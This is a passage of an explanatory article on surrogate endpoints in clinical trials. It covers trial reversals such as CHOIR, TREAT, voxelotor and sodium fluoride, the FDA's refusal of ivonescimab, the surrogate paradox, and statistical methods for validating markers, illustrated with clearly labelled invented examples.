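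| | CHOIR, higher target | CHOIR, lower target | TREAT, darbepoetin | TREAT, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 715 | 717 | 2,012 | 2,026 |
| Main outcome | 125 | 97 | 632 | 602 |
| Deaths from any cause | 52 | 36 | 412 | 395 |
| Strokes | 12 | 12 | 101 | 53 |

In CHOIR the hazard ratio for the main outcome was 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74), so the higher target did harm, although the difference in deaths could have been due to chance. In TREAT the main outcome was much the same in both groups (hazard ratio 1.05, 0.94 to 1.17), but the stroke rate nearly doubled (1.92, 1.38 to 2.68). Whether TREAT counts as a reversal or only as a lack of benefit depends on which outcome is used.

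Patients in TREAT did benefit from darbepoetin. Those taking it reported slightly less fatigue, and 297 of them needed a blood transfusion, compared with 496 on placebo. Treating 100 patients for about two and a half years would spare about ten of them a transfusion and cause two or three strokes. Few people would accept that trade, but patients waiting for a kidney transplant have a particular reason to avoid transfusions, because transfusions can make it harder to find a matching donor organ. In 2011 the FDA advised doctors to give kidney patients no more of these drugs than they need to avoid transfusions.

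### Voxelotor

In sickle cell disease, abnormal haemoglobin sticks together and bends red blood cells into a sickle shape. The cells break up early, which causes anaemia, and they block small blood vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain. Voxelotor binds to haemoglobin and makes it less likely to stick together. In a trial of 274 patients, haemoglobin rose by more than one gram per decilitre in 51% of those on the higher dose, compared with 7% on placebo. Pain attacks were slightly less frequent with voxelotor, but the difference was not statistically significant. The FDA granted voxelotor accelerated approval in November 2019 because of the rise in haemoglobin.

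Pfizer, which had bought the manufacturer, withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024. In a trial of 236 children at high risk of stroke, eight had died on voxelotor and two on placebo. In a second trial, of patients with leg ulcers, more patients died than the researchers expected. In two registries, patients had more pain attacks while taking the drug than before they started it.

Eight deaths against two is fairly weak evidence of harm. If voxelotor were harmless and the groups were the same size, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The other findings make harm more likely, but neither comes from a randomised comparison. Voxelotor is therefore only a suspected reversal. Pfizer could still reasonably withdraw it without waiting for proof, because doctors had been prescribing it for nearly five years and nobody had shown that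 it helped patients feel better or live longer.

### Bone density

*Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists bone density among the surrogates whose link with disease is in considerable doubt. The best-known reason is sodium fluoride, which Lawrence Riggs and colleagues tested in a four-year trial reported in 1990. Of the 202 women in the trial, all with osteoporosis, half took fluoride and half took a placebo, and all took calcium. Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. Yet the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The difference in spinal fractures could be due to chance, but the difference in other fractures was statistically significant.

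Alendronate, which slows the breakdown of old bone, raised bone density less than fluoride did but reduced fractures. In a 1996 trial of 2,027 women who already had a spinal fracture, spinal bone density after three years was about 6% higher on alendronate than on placebo. X-rays showed new spinal fractures in 8% of women taking alendronate and 15% of those on placebo, and hip fractures occurred in 1.1% and 2.2%, respectively. A doctor who chose between the two drugs by bone density would have picked fluoride. Bone density seems to be a reasonable guide for drugs that work like alendronate, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for a drug that builds bone in a new way.

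### The refusal of ivonescimab

In November 2026 the FDA refused to accept a delay in tumour growth as enough. The drug was ivonescimab, an antibody that blocks two proteins. One of them, PD-1, holds back immune cells, and the other, VEGF, helps tumours grow blood vessels. The company, Summit Therapeutics, wanted to sell it for lung cancer with a mutation in a gene called EGFR, for patients who had already taken a drug aimed at that mutation. In its HARMONi trial, 438 patients received chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or a placebo. OncLive's *FDA Issues CRL to Ivonescimab Plus Chemo* (2026) gives the results:

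| | Ivonescimab | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 6.8 months | 4.4 months | 0.52 (0.41–0.66) |
| Median overall survival | 16.8 months | 14.0 months | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |
| Serious side effects of treatment | 28.0% | 15.1% | |

The FDA concluded that slower progression did not justify the risks without a significant gain in survival. MarketWatch's *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs* (2026) quotes an analyst who says the agency had already told Summit it would need such a gain.

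Ivonescimab delayed death by slightly longer than it delayed progression, with median delays of 2.8 and 2.4 months. Most of the benefit seems to disappear when measured by hazard ratios, which compare rates. A delay of that length is more than half of the 4.4 months before progression on placebo but only a fifth of the 14 months before death, so it reduces the death rate much less than the progression rate. The smaller effect is also much harder to detect in a trial of 438 patients.

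Leighl (2026) reports in *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab* that longer follow-up gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.76, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.95. This analysis was unplanned, and a company that keeps analysing its data after a near miss has more chances of a lucky result. But the estimate has barely changed, and the interval narrowed mainly because more deaths had occurred. Leighl, who worked on the trial and admits to bias, believes the survival gain is real. She suggests that the FDA was wary because earlier VEGF drugs had delayed progression in lung and other cancers without lengthening life.

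Other trials also suggest that the drug works. *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in a separate trial, people lived longer on ivonescimab than on Keytruda, a widely used PD-1 drug. About two weeks after the refusal, Summit announced that in another trial, with 603 patients, ivonescimab plus chemotherapy had delayed progression by four months more than Keytruda plus chemotherapy. *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the difference in survival was not yet significant. Ivonescimab probably prolongs life modestly. The FDA was still entitled to ask for proof that it does, but it does not ask most makers of cancer drugs for proof of longer survival.

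### Markers that have served patients well

HIV *viral load*, the amount of virus in the blood, is among the most successful surrogates. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* lists it among the markers that regulators accept in place of a clinical outcome, which here is the development of AIDS. A 1997 trial of 1,156 patients compared a standard pair of drugs with the same pair plus a third, indinavir, and the three drugs suppressed the virus much further. Of the patients on three drugs, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. The death rates alone were 1.4% and 3.1%. Later drugs act on the virus at other points in its life cycle, and regulators have approved them because they lower viral load.

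The count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, has a less consistent record. Regulators relied on it when they approved the early HIV drugs, and they were right to accept a rising count as early evidence for antiviral drugs. But a rising count was not evidence for interleukin-2, a protein that makes CD4 cells multiply without attacking the virus. In ESPRIT, a trial with 4,111 patients on standard HIV drugs, those who also received interleukin-2 had on average 159 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre, but they were about as likely as the others to die or develop a serious infection linked to AIDS (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.75 to 1.16).

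Blood pressure has the broadest support of any surrogate, because researchers have tested many kinds of drug that lower it. In 2016 Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with 613,815 people. For every 10-point fall in systolic pressure, strokes fell by 27%, coronary heart disease by 17% and deaths from any cause by 13%. If the effect compounds with each 10-point fall, the woman whose reading fell from 160 to 140 has cut her risk of stroke by almost half.

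Even so, drugs that lower blood pressure by similar amounts don't always protect patients equally. In the same analysis, beta-blockers prevented fewer strokes than other drugs did. ALLHAT, an American trial, compared doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels, with an old diuretic. The researchers stopped the doxazosin part of the trial in 2000 because patients taking it had developed heart failure at twice the rate of those on the diuretic (relative risk 2.04, 1.79 to 2.32), although their average blood pressure was only two or three points higher. Death rates were similar in the two groups. Judged by blood pressure alone, the two drugs would have looked nearly equal, though doxazosin may still be better than no treatment.

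### Why the rate of reversal is unknown

The evidence suggests that patients often benefit less than expected from the improvement in a marker, and that many cancer drugs never show a survival benefit. Large reversals seem to be uncommon, but nobody can give a percentage, mainly because most surrogates are never followed by a trial of clinical outcomes.

Even trials meant to confirm a benefit often measure another surrogate. AACR reports that the FDA converted 48 accelerated approvals for cancer to regular approval between 2013 and 2023, only 40% of them based on longer survival. Another 44% were based on progression-free survival, and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage. Outside cancer, the FDA had converted 19 of 50 accelerated approvals, 10 of them based on surrogates, according to Craven (2025) in *Study*. For seven of the 19 products, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as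 the original one. Ian Liu, who led the research, told Craven that the FDA cannot ask for more trials after conversion. The manufacturer then has little reason to run one, because the result might be bad.

The drugs that do get an outcome trial are not a fair sample. Some are tested because they are already popular or because somebody suspects harm, which would make reversals look too common. Others are tested because a company expects a good result and pays for the trial, which would have the opposite effect. We can't easily tell which bias is stronger.

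The heart trials that the FDA required for new diabetes drugs from 2008 come closest to a fair sample, because companies had to study heart risks whether or not anyone suspected a problem. None of the first eight found an increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined, although saxagliptin raised admissions for heart failure. That is reassuring, but eight is a small number. If each trial is an independent test, the highest true rate of reversal that would still give no reversals in eight trials at least 5% of the time is:

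1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

So the true rate for drugs of this kind could be anywhere from zero to nearly a third. Even if we knew it, we could infer little from it about cancer drugs or bone drugs.

Even a large outcome trial can miss a small harm from a drug that improves a marker. If a drug raised yearly deaths from 5% to 5.5%, a trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Among a million people taking the drug, 5,000 more would die each year.

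## Why can a marker improve while patients get worse?

Knowing how such failures come about helps a doctor judge the next drug more than counting past failures does. Fleming and DeMets diagram the possibilities, with arrows running from a disease to the clinical outcome and the marker lying either on one of those paths or off to the side.

In the ideal case, the disease and the treatment both affect the outcome only by changing the marker. Even then, the change in the marker may be too small or too brief to help anyone. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, compare two drugs that dissolve the clot behind a heart attack. An hour after patients entered one trial, blood was flowing well through the blocked artery in 51% of those on reteplase and 37% of those on alteplase. Yet in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% died within 30 days on reteplase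 and 7.22% on alteplase. Half an hour into the first trial, blood had been flowing well in only 27% of patients on reteplase, compared with 39% on alteplase. This early blood flow may have mattered most, in which case the researchers looked at the right marker too late.

### Four departures from the ideal

A marker may predict an outcome without helping to cause it. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells are less likely to infect their babies. But in a 2010 talk, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Fleming argued that raising the mother's CD4 count with interleukin-2 would not protect the baby. The amount of virus in her blood affects both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission, so a drug that raises the count without reducing the virus does not change the risk.

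A disease may also harm patients in several ways, while the treatment affects only the one that involves the marker. Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. SmithKline Beecham's vaccine produced more of two antibodies that researchers regarded as leading markers of protection, but it reduced cases by only 58%, compared with 85% for Aventis Pasteur's. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine also contained other components of the bacterium, and the immune response to those probably explains the difference.

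Sometimes a treatment works through a mechanism that doesn't affect the marker. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Doctors hoped that interferon-gamma would restore the killing, and at first planned a trial too short to measure much else, but they lengthened it before it began. Interferon-gamma reduced serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria, so the shorter trial would have led them to reject an effective drug.

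Finally, a treatment may have effects outside the disease process. These off-target effects probably explain the deaths on encainide and flecainide. Fleming puts milrinone, a drug for heart failure, in the same group. It makes the heart beat more forcefully, and patients' hearts pumped more blood and they could exercise for longer. But in a randomised trial, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo.

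These neat pairings of diagram and drug come mostly from Fleming's later work. In the 1996 paper, Fleming and DeMets matched the diagrams to a table of failed surrogates, called the matches speculative, and marked more than one diagram as plausible for most of the failures. In one of their examples, adding leucovorin to an older drug for advanced bowel cancer doubled the share of patients whose tumours shrank, from 11% to 23%, but patients lived no longer (relative risk of death 0.97). Most of the tumours shrank without disappearing, some soon grew back, and the treatment was toxic. Any of these could explain why patients lived no longer, and the trials can't show how much each contributed.

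Fleming and DeMets thought off-target effects were usually the most plausible explanation. These effects also most easily explain why patients get worse. If the marker is not on the disease's causal path, or the treatment changes only one of several paths, patients may gain little or nothing, but neither case explains why more of them would die.

### An off-target effect in numbers

The following figures are invented, though they have roughly the shape of CAST. Suppose that 5% of untreated patients die each year. A drug suppresses irregular heartbeats in every patient who takes it, and this prevents one death per 100 patients. The drug also slows the heart's electrical signals, which causes six deaths per 100. The yearly death rate on the drug is:

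5% − 1% + 6% = 10%

The drug doubles the death rate, although the marker improved in everyone and the improvement did some good.

In this example, a drug can prevent at most the five deaths that would have happened anyway, but the number of deaths it can cause has no such limit. This makes a drug more likely to do more harm than good in people at low risk. Suppose a better marker prevents a fifth of all deaths, and an off-target effect kills 3 people in 1,000 each year. Where 20% of untreated patients die each year, the drug prevents 40 deaths per 1,000, far more than the 3 it causes. Where only 1% die, it prevents 2 and causes 3. A drug for healthy people therefore needs better evidence of safety than one for people who are very ill.

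An outcome trial measures only the sum of a drug's effects. Fleming asked his audience to imagine a diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, exactly as its effect on HbA1c predicts. The drug could work entirely by lowering HbA1c, or it might also protect the heart in one other way and damage it in another, with those two effects cancelling out. In the second case, a similar drug that caused the damage without the extra protection would do worse than its HbA1c results suggested.

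### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the surrogate paradox its name and a formal definition. It uses the *average causal effect*, or ACE, which is the difference between the average result if everyone had the treatment and the average result if nobody did. The ACE of a marker is defined in the same way, by comparing a good reading in everyone with a bad reading in everyone. If higher values are better for both the marker and the outcome, the paradox occurs when:

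ACE(treatment → marker) > 0

ACE(marker → outcome) > 0

ACE(treatment → outcome) < 0

This definition is stricter than the everyday version of the paradox, which requires only that people with a better marker tend to do better. Here, improving the marker must cause better outcomes on average. The invented drug above meets the definition because suppressing the heartbeats did save lives.

Chen, Geng and Jia also proved that the paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. Knowing that the links from treatment to marker and from marker to outcome are both positive is therefore not enough to tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

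In 2013 the statistician Tyler VanderWeele described three routes to the paradox. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, VanderWeele also proposed three questions for judging whether a marker might mislead:

- Might the treatment harm patients directly, without going through the marker?
- Might something else explain why people with a better marker do better?
- Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those in whom the marker affects the outcome?

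If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the marker, though this is still a judgement. CAST is an example of the direct effect. The other two routes are harder to picture without numbers.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose that half of all patients are robust and half are frail, and that doctors can't tell which is which. Raising the marker lowers everyone's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but robust patients are much more likely to have a high marker to begin with. (These figures are invented too.)

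| | Robust patients | Frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a high marker | 80% | 20% |
| Survival with a low marker | 95% | 70% |
| Survival with a high marker | 90% | 65% |

Four-fifths of the patients with a high marker are robust, so their survival rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%. Among patients with a low marker, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that survival is 10 percentage points higher among patients with a high marker, and might well recommend a drug that raises it, even though the drug would kill 5 more patients in every 100 whose marker it raised.

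This is the paradox only in its everyday sense, because the marker is harmful and only looks protective. A hidden common cause can't make patients worse unless the marker itself has some harmful effect like this. If the marker has no effect, raising it is useless but safe, which is roughly what happened when dalcetrapib raised HDL.

The Normal Hematocrit trial may be a real example. Its 1,233 patients with kidney failure took either a standard or a high dose of the anaemia drug epoetin. The marker was *hematocrit*, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. In both groups, patients who reached a hematocrit ten points higher were 30% less likely to die. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points, so Fleming calculates that it should have cut deaths by at least a quarter. Instead, the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher on the high dose.

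The most likely reason the correlation was misleading is that healthier patients respond better to epoetin, just as patients with a good outlook responded better to the drugs in CAST. Fleming and Powers attribute the harm itself to off-target effects, including blood clots. But blood with more red cells is also thicker, which could make clots more likely. If that was the cause, the harm came from raising the marker itself. The trial's results fit both explanations, so a drug that raised hematocrit without epoetin's other effects would be safe only if the harm was off-target.

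### When the two links hold in different people

The last route needs neither a direct effect nor a marker that is harmful on average. In this invented example, the treatment acts only through the marker:

| | 60% of patients | 40% of patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of treatment on the marker | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Effect on survival of raising the marker by 1 | −10 points | +30 points | +6 points |
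| Effect of treatment on survival | −10 points | 0 | −6 points |

On average, a higher marker improves survival by 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 30 = 6 points. But the treatment raises the marker only in the 60% of patients whom a higher marker harms, so survival falls by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Multiplying the treatment's average effect on the marker (0.6) by the marker's average effect on survival (6 points) would have predicted a gain of 3.6 points.

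It may seem far-fetched that a better marker would harm most patients. Chen, Geng and Jia constructed an example about an antiarrhythmic drug in which a better marker harms nobody. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give the figures, which are also invented:

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
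| Arrhythmia under control, without and with the drug | 98% and 79% | 2% and 99% | +62 points |
| Survival, with arrhythmia uncontrolled and controlled | 0% and 98% | 98% and 99% | +30 points |
| Effect of the drug on survival | −18.6 points | +1.0 point | −4.9 points |

The drug works very well in the larger group, but nearly all of those patients would have survived anyway. In the smaller group, an uncontrolled arrhythmia is always fatal, and the drug makes the arrhythmia more common. The marker improves greatly on average, but 5 more patients in every 100 die.

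These numbers are extreme, and they don't describe CAST. The researchers randomised only patients who had already responded to a drug, so the drug can't have made the beats worse in many of them. A direct effect is a much better explanation for the CAST result. The mismatch is more worrying when researchers report only the average change in a marker and don't check whether it got worse in some patients.

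Averages can hide harm to some patients even when there is no formal paradox. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) discusses warfarin, which prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot. Preventing strokes helps people live longer, but some patients on warfarin die of bleeding. In one of the paper's invented examples, the treatment worsens nobody's marker, a better marker harms nobody, and 3% more patients do well with treatment than without it. Yet 23.5% of patients do badly with the treatment and would have done well without it. Ma and colleagues prove that if the treatment acts only through the marker, this can't happen when the marker has just two values, such as normal and abnormal, but can when it has three or more.

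### Which conditions rule out the paradox?

The simplest case is one in which the treatment acts only through the marker and nothing hidden affects both the marker and the outcome. For a marker and an outcome with two values each, Yin and colleagues note that the effects then multiply:

ACE(treatment → outcome) = ACE(treatment → marker) × ACE(marker → outcome)

Even when a treatment improves a marker and a better marker improves health, the treatment is only certain to help patients if no hidden cause affects both the marker and health. Researchers can't confirm from the data that there is no such cause, and in medicine there nearly always is one, such as general frailty.

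VanderWeele's conditions allow for hidden causes. Take any group of patients who are alike in every hidden factor that affects both the marker and the outcome. Within each such group, three things must be true on average:

- the treatment doesn't make the marker worse
- a better marker doesn't make the outcome worse
- the treatment doesn't make the outcome worse for patients with the same marker value

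The two mismatch examples each violate one of the first two conditions, and CAST very probably violated the last. If all the conditions hold, the paradox cannot occur, but checking them would require sorting patients by factors that nobody has measured. Researchers can only argue from biology that the conditions are likely to hold.

A randomised trial doesn't solve this problem because, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, no patient is ever observed both with and without the treatment. A trial shows how the marker and the outcome are distributed in each group, but not which patients' markers the treatment changed or what would have happened to those patients otherwise. Their method considers a range of ways the two groups' results could fit together and gives the marker credit only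 for what it predicts in the worst case. If the data are compatible with the marker pointing the wrong way, the credit shrinks towards zero. Most methods are less cautious. For example, the method in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) screens thousands of genes as possible markers, but it still needs extra assumptions to avoid the paradox.

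Ma and colleagues describe two conditions that can be checked, which Wu, He and Geng published in 2011. The first is that patients with a better marker have better outcomes on average in at least one of the two groups, treated or untreated. The second is that treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones at every level of the marker. If both conditions hold and the treatment shifts patients towards better marker values, it can't have made the average outcome worse, whether or not there are hidden causes.

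In the Normal Hematocrit trial, patients with a higher hematocrit did better in both groups. The high dose raised hematocrit, yet patients on it did worse. So at some levels of hematocrit, patients on the high dose must have done worse than patients on the standard dose with the same reading. This is a useful warning about the marker, but discovering it requires outcomes from both groups, and by then the trial has already shown that the high dose is harmful.

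Yin and colleagues wanted a check that would work before anyone had counted outcomes on the new treatment. They assume that researchers know three things: how the marker responds to the new treatment, how both the marker and the outcome behave under the old one, and how much the marker affects the outcome on average. If the treatment acts only through the marker, then its effect on survival is at least:

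effect of marker on survival − share of treated patients with a bad marker − share of untreated patients who have a good marker and survive

To see why, imagine one world in which every patient has a good marker and another in which every patient has a bad one. The difference in survival between them is the marker's average effect. The treated group can fall short of the first world only because some treated patients still have a bad marker. The untreated group can do better than the second world only because some untreated patients have a good marker and survive. Subtracting both shares gives the worst that the treatment could do. If the result is above zero, the paradox is impossible. (The paper also derives a second bound, and it is enough to pass either.)

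In the antiarrhythmic example, 7% of treated patients have a bad marker, and 30.2% of untreated patients have a good one and survive. The drug's effect on the marker would have to exceed the sum of these, 37.2 percentage points, to pass the check. The effect is only 30.1 points, so the check correctly does not clear the drug.

A failed check doesn't mean that the paradox has occurred. Yin and colleagues describe two hypothetical populations that would produce exactly the same data. In both, the treatment improves the marker in an extra 10% of patients, and a good marker raises survival by 20 points on average. The treatment raises survival by 14 points in one population and lowers it by 10 points in the other. No analysis of the data could tell the two populations apart, and Yin and colleagues prove that this is true whenever their check fails. They also prove that it is never enough to know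 only that the marker's average effect is positive.

They then tried the check on blood pressure, using readings from a part of ACCORD that tested intensive blood-pressure treatment and ten-year deaths from UKPDS. They estimated that having normal blood pressure raises the chance of surviving ten years by 1.35 percentage points. To rule out the paradox, the effect would have to exceed 68.8 points, or 92.7 if the treatment might also affect survival directly. Assuming no direct effect, the data are consistent with intensive treatment doing anything from lowering survival by 33 points to raising it by 16.5.

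Yin and colleagues conclude that trials of blood-pressure drugs should also count long-term deaths. That is sensible advice, but their check is too strict to help much in deciding which markers to trust. When most untreated patients have a good marker and survive, the check requires an enormous effect, which no marker for a common chronic disease is likely to reach. It also has to allow for every population that fits the data, including ones no doctor would find plausible. The many outcome trials of blood-pressure drugs are a better guide.

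## How is a marker tested before it is trusted?

The first formal test of a surrogate required only one trial in which researchers measured both the marker and the clinical outcome. This is much less data than researchers have collected on blood pressure.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a marker that would give the right answer to a yes-or-no question: does the treatment affect the outcome? Write Z for the treatment, S for the marker and T for the outcome, and let P(T | S) mean the probability of the outcome among patients with a given marker value. In the summary by Buyse (2008), the criteria require three things:

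- the treatment changes the marker: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
- the marker predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T)
- the marker fully captures the treatment's effect on the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Some versions, such as the one in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, add that the treatment must affect the outcome.

The last of the three conditions is the hard one. Suppose 40% of untreated patients have a good marker. Of these, 5% die, compared with 15% of those with a bad marker, so 11% die overall. A drug raises the share with a good marker to 70%. If treated patients also die at rates of 5% with a good marker and 15% with a bad one, their overall death rate is 8%. The condition then holds, because patients with the same marker have the same risk whether or not they took the drug.

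Prentice called this criterion "rather restrictive". A marker fails it if the drug has any off-target effect that matters to the outcome. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, patients with a higher hematocrit did better in both groups, but the marker did not reflect the harm from the high dose. Fleming and Powers think researchers could in theory argue from biology that a marker captures all of a drug's effect on the outcome. Researchers would have to know all the main pathways of the disease and all the important effects of the drug, and they rarely do.

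A trial can't prove the condition either. Researchers may find no difference between treated and untreated patients with the same marker value because the trial is too small, so a marker is more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one. Hidden causes are another difficulty, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same good reading is not a fair test of the drug, because a treated patient may be a frail person whose marker the drug improved, while an untreated patient is more likely to be robust.

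Even a marker that meets the condition can mislead. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that a treatment that affects the outcome must then also affect the marker, but a treatment can affect the marker without affecting the outcome. For example, if patients with bad and middling readings die at the same rate, a drug that moves patients from bad to middling would improve the marker without helping anyone live longer. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

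### The proportion of the effect explained

Since almost every marker fails a test of full capture, statisticians looked for a measure of degree. The *proportion of treatment effect explained* compares a treatment's whole effect on the outcome with the effect that remains among patients with the same marker value:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect at the same marker value ÷ whole effect)

Here are four invented drugs. Each raises the share of patients with a good marker from 40% to 70%, in the population described above.

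| | Deaths, good marker | Deaths, bad marker | All deaths | Whole effect | Effect at the same marker value | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 5% | 15% | 11% | | | |
| Drug A | 5% | 15% | 8% | −3 points | 0 | 100% |
| Drug B | 4% | 14% | 7% | −4 points | −1 point | 75% |
| Drug C | 7% | 17% | 10% | −1 point | +2 points | 300% |
| Drug D | 9% | 19% | 12% | +1 point | +4 points | −300% |

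With every drug, the change in the marker prevents three deaths per 100 patients. Drug B prevents one more in some other way, so the marker explains three-quarters of the benefit. Drug C has an off-target effect that kills two patients per 100, so the benefit from the marker is three times the net benefit to patients. Drug D improves the marker but harms patients overall, which is the surrogate paradox, so its figure is negative. The "proportion" can therefore exceed 100% or turn negative when a drug helps patients in one way and harms them in another, which is when doctors most need a warning. Fleming's imagined diabetes drug would score 100% even if it had two large off-target effects that cancelled out.

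The proportion explained is also very imprecise. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 patients die on drug B and 110 of 1,000 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the drug's total effect on mortality runs from 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Even if researchers knew that the marker accounted for exactly 3 points, the proportion explained could be anything from 46% to 200%.

### Comparing many trials

In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a method that uses data from many trials and separates two kinds of association. *Individual-level association* is how well a patient's marker predicts that patient's outcome. *Trial-level association* is how well a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. Doctors need the first to tell a patient what to expect, but regulators need the second to decide on a new drug.

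To measure it, researchers plot each trial as a point and fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on marker + error

R² = 1 − (variation around the line ÷ total variation in the effects on the outcome)

This R² is the square of the correlation that surveys of surrogates usually report.

Six invented trials show how much the two levels can differ. Each tests a different drug and is so large that chance doesn't affect the results. In the control groups, 20% of patients have a good marker. Of those, 5% die, compared with 15% of the rest. Every 10-point rise in the share of patients with a good marker prevents one death per 100 patients, but the drugs have other effects too. A minus sign means the drug caused deaths.

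| Trial | Rise in share with a good marker | Deaths prevented through the marker, per 100 | Deaths prevented by other effects | Net deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 points | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 points | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 points | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| 5 | 50 points | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 60 points | 6 | −2 | 4 |

In all twelve groups, treated and untreated, the odds of dying are roughly two to five times as high for patients with a bad marker as for patients with a good one, so a doctor could rely on the marker to judge a patient's outlook. But across the trials, the R² between the drugs' effects on the marker and their effects on deaths is only 0.05. The drug in trial 4 improved the marker greatly but caused two extra deaths per 100 patients, while the drug in trial 1 improved it least and prevented three deaths per 100.

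Now suppose the drugs' other effects were smaller, so that the net deaths prevented were 1.6, 1.1, 3.3, 4.3, 4.1 and 6.6. R² would be 0.87, although the marker would predict individual patients' outcomes about as well as before.

A regulator can't tell from a high R² how much a new drug has to improve the marker. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure for this, the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a real benefit. Researchers calculate a 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in one new trial would probably fall, and find the smallest improvement in the marker for which the whole interval is on the side of benefit. With the smaller off-target effects, the surrogate threshold effect is about 24 points. A drug that raised the share with a good marker by 20 points would probably save lives, but six trials are too few to be confident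 of it. With the original figures there is no threshold, because no improvement in the marker, however large, would be enough to safely assume a benefit.

Real data are usually messier. In *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival*, She, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested *minimal residual disease*, the trace of cancer that remains after treatment. Laboratories can now detect one cancer cell among 10,000 or more. Across four follicular lymphoma trials with 1,332 patients, those with no detectable cancer had about 2.5 times the odds of staying free of progression. But R² across the trials was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.83. Leaving out one trial raised R² to 0.97 (0.78 to 1.00).

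They had a reason to leave it out. Its two groups received different treatments after the initial phase, and the experimental group did worse. The researchers seem to have measured the marker at the end of the initial phase, before the treatments diverged, so it could hardly have predicted the difference. But future trials could easily have the same problem. With only four trials, including or excluding one decides whether the marker looks nearly perfect or nearly useless. Three of the four authors work for AstraZeneca, which makes cancer drugs. The outcome they used, progression-free survival, is itself a surrogate.

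According to She and colleagues, the FDA has not set an official pass mark, and researchers often look for an R² of at least 0.8 with a confidence interval that stays above 0.6.

In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2025) call comparing many trials the gold standard for testing a marker, but add that researchers often leave the method's assumptions unstated. One of these assumptions must be that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones.

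### One marker, one disease, one class of drug

Blood pressure is the best example of a thoroughly validated marker, but it predicts some outcomes better than others. Fleming and Powers describe the evidence that FDA advisers considered in June 2005, which came from randomised trials with 500,000 patients in total. The analysis needed that many because it assessed five classes of drug separately, including diuretics and beta-blockers, in case their off-target effects differed. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly, as the doxazosin result had suggested.

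How well a marker predicts survival also depends on the disease. According to the Institute for Progress, progression-free survival is a good guide to overall survival in advanced bowel cancer but a poor one in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed progression, but later trials found that it did not help patients live longer. The Institute may overstate how good the marker is even for bowel cancer, since the recent review of bowel cancer surrogates found that progression-free survival explained only 55% of the variation once the cancer had spread.

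A marker that is reliable for one class of drug may not be reliable for a new one, according to Fleming and Powers, because the new class may differ in how much or how long it changes the marker, in how it acts on the rest of the disease, or in its off-target effects. Statin trials supported LDL cholesterol as a surrogate, but they could not show that torcetrapib, a drug from a different class, would raise aldosterone.

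The line in the six invented trials describes only those six drugs. A seventh drug with a new mechanism has an off-target effect of unknown size, and adding more patients to the old trials would not reveal it.

### Carrying a marker to a new study

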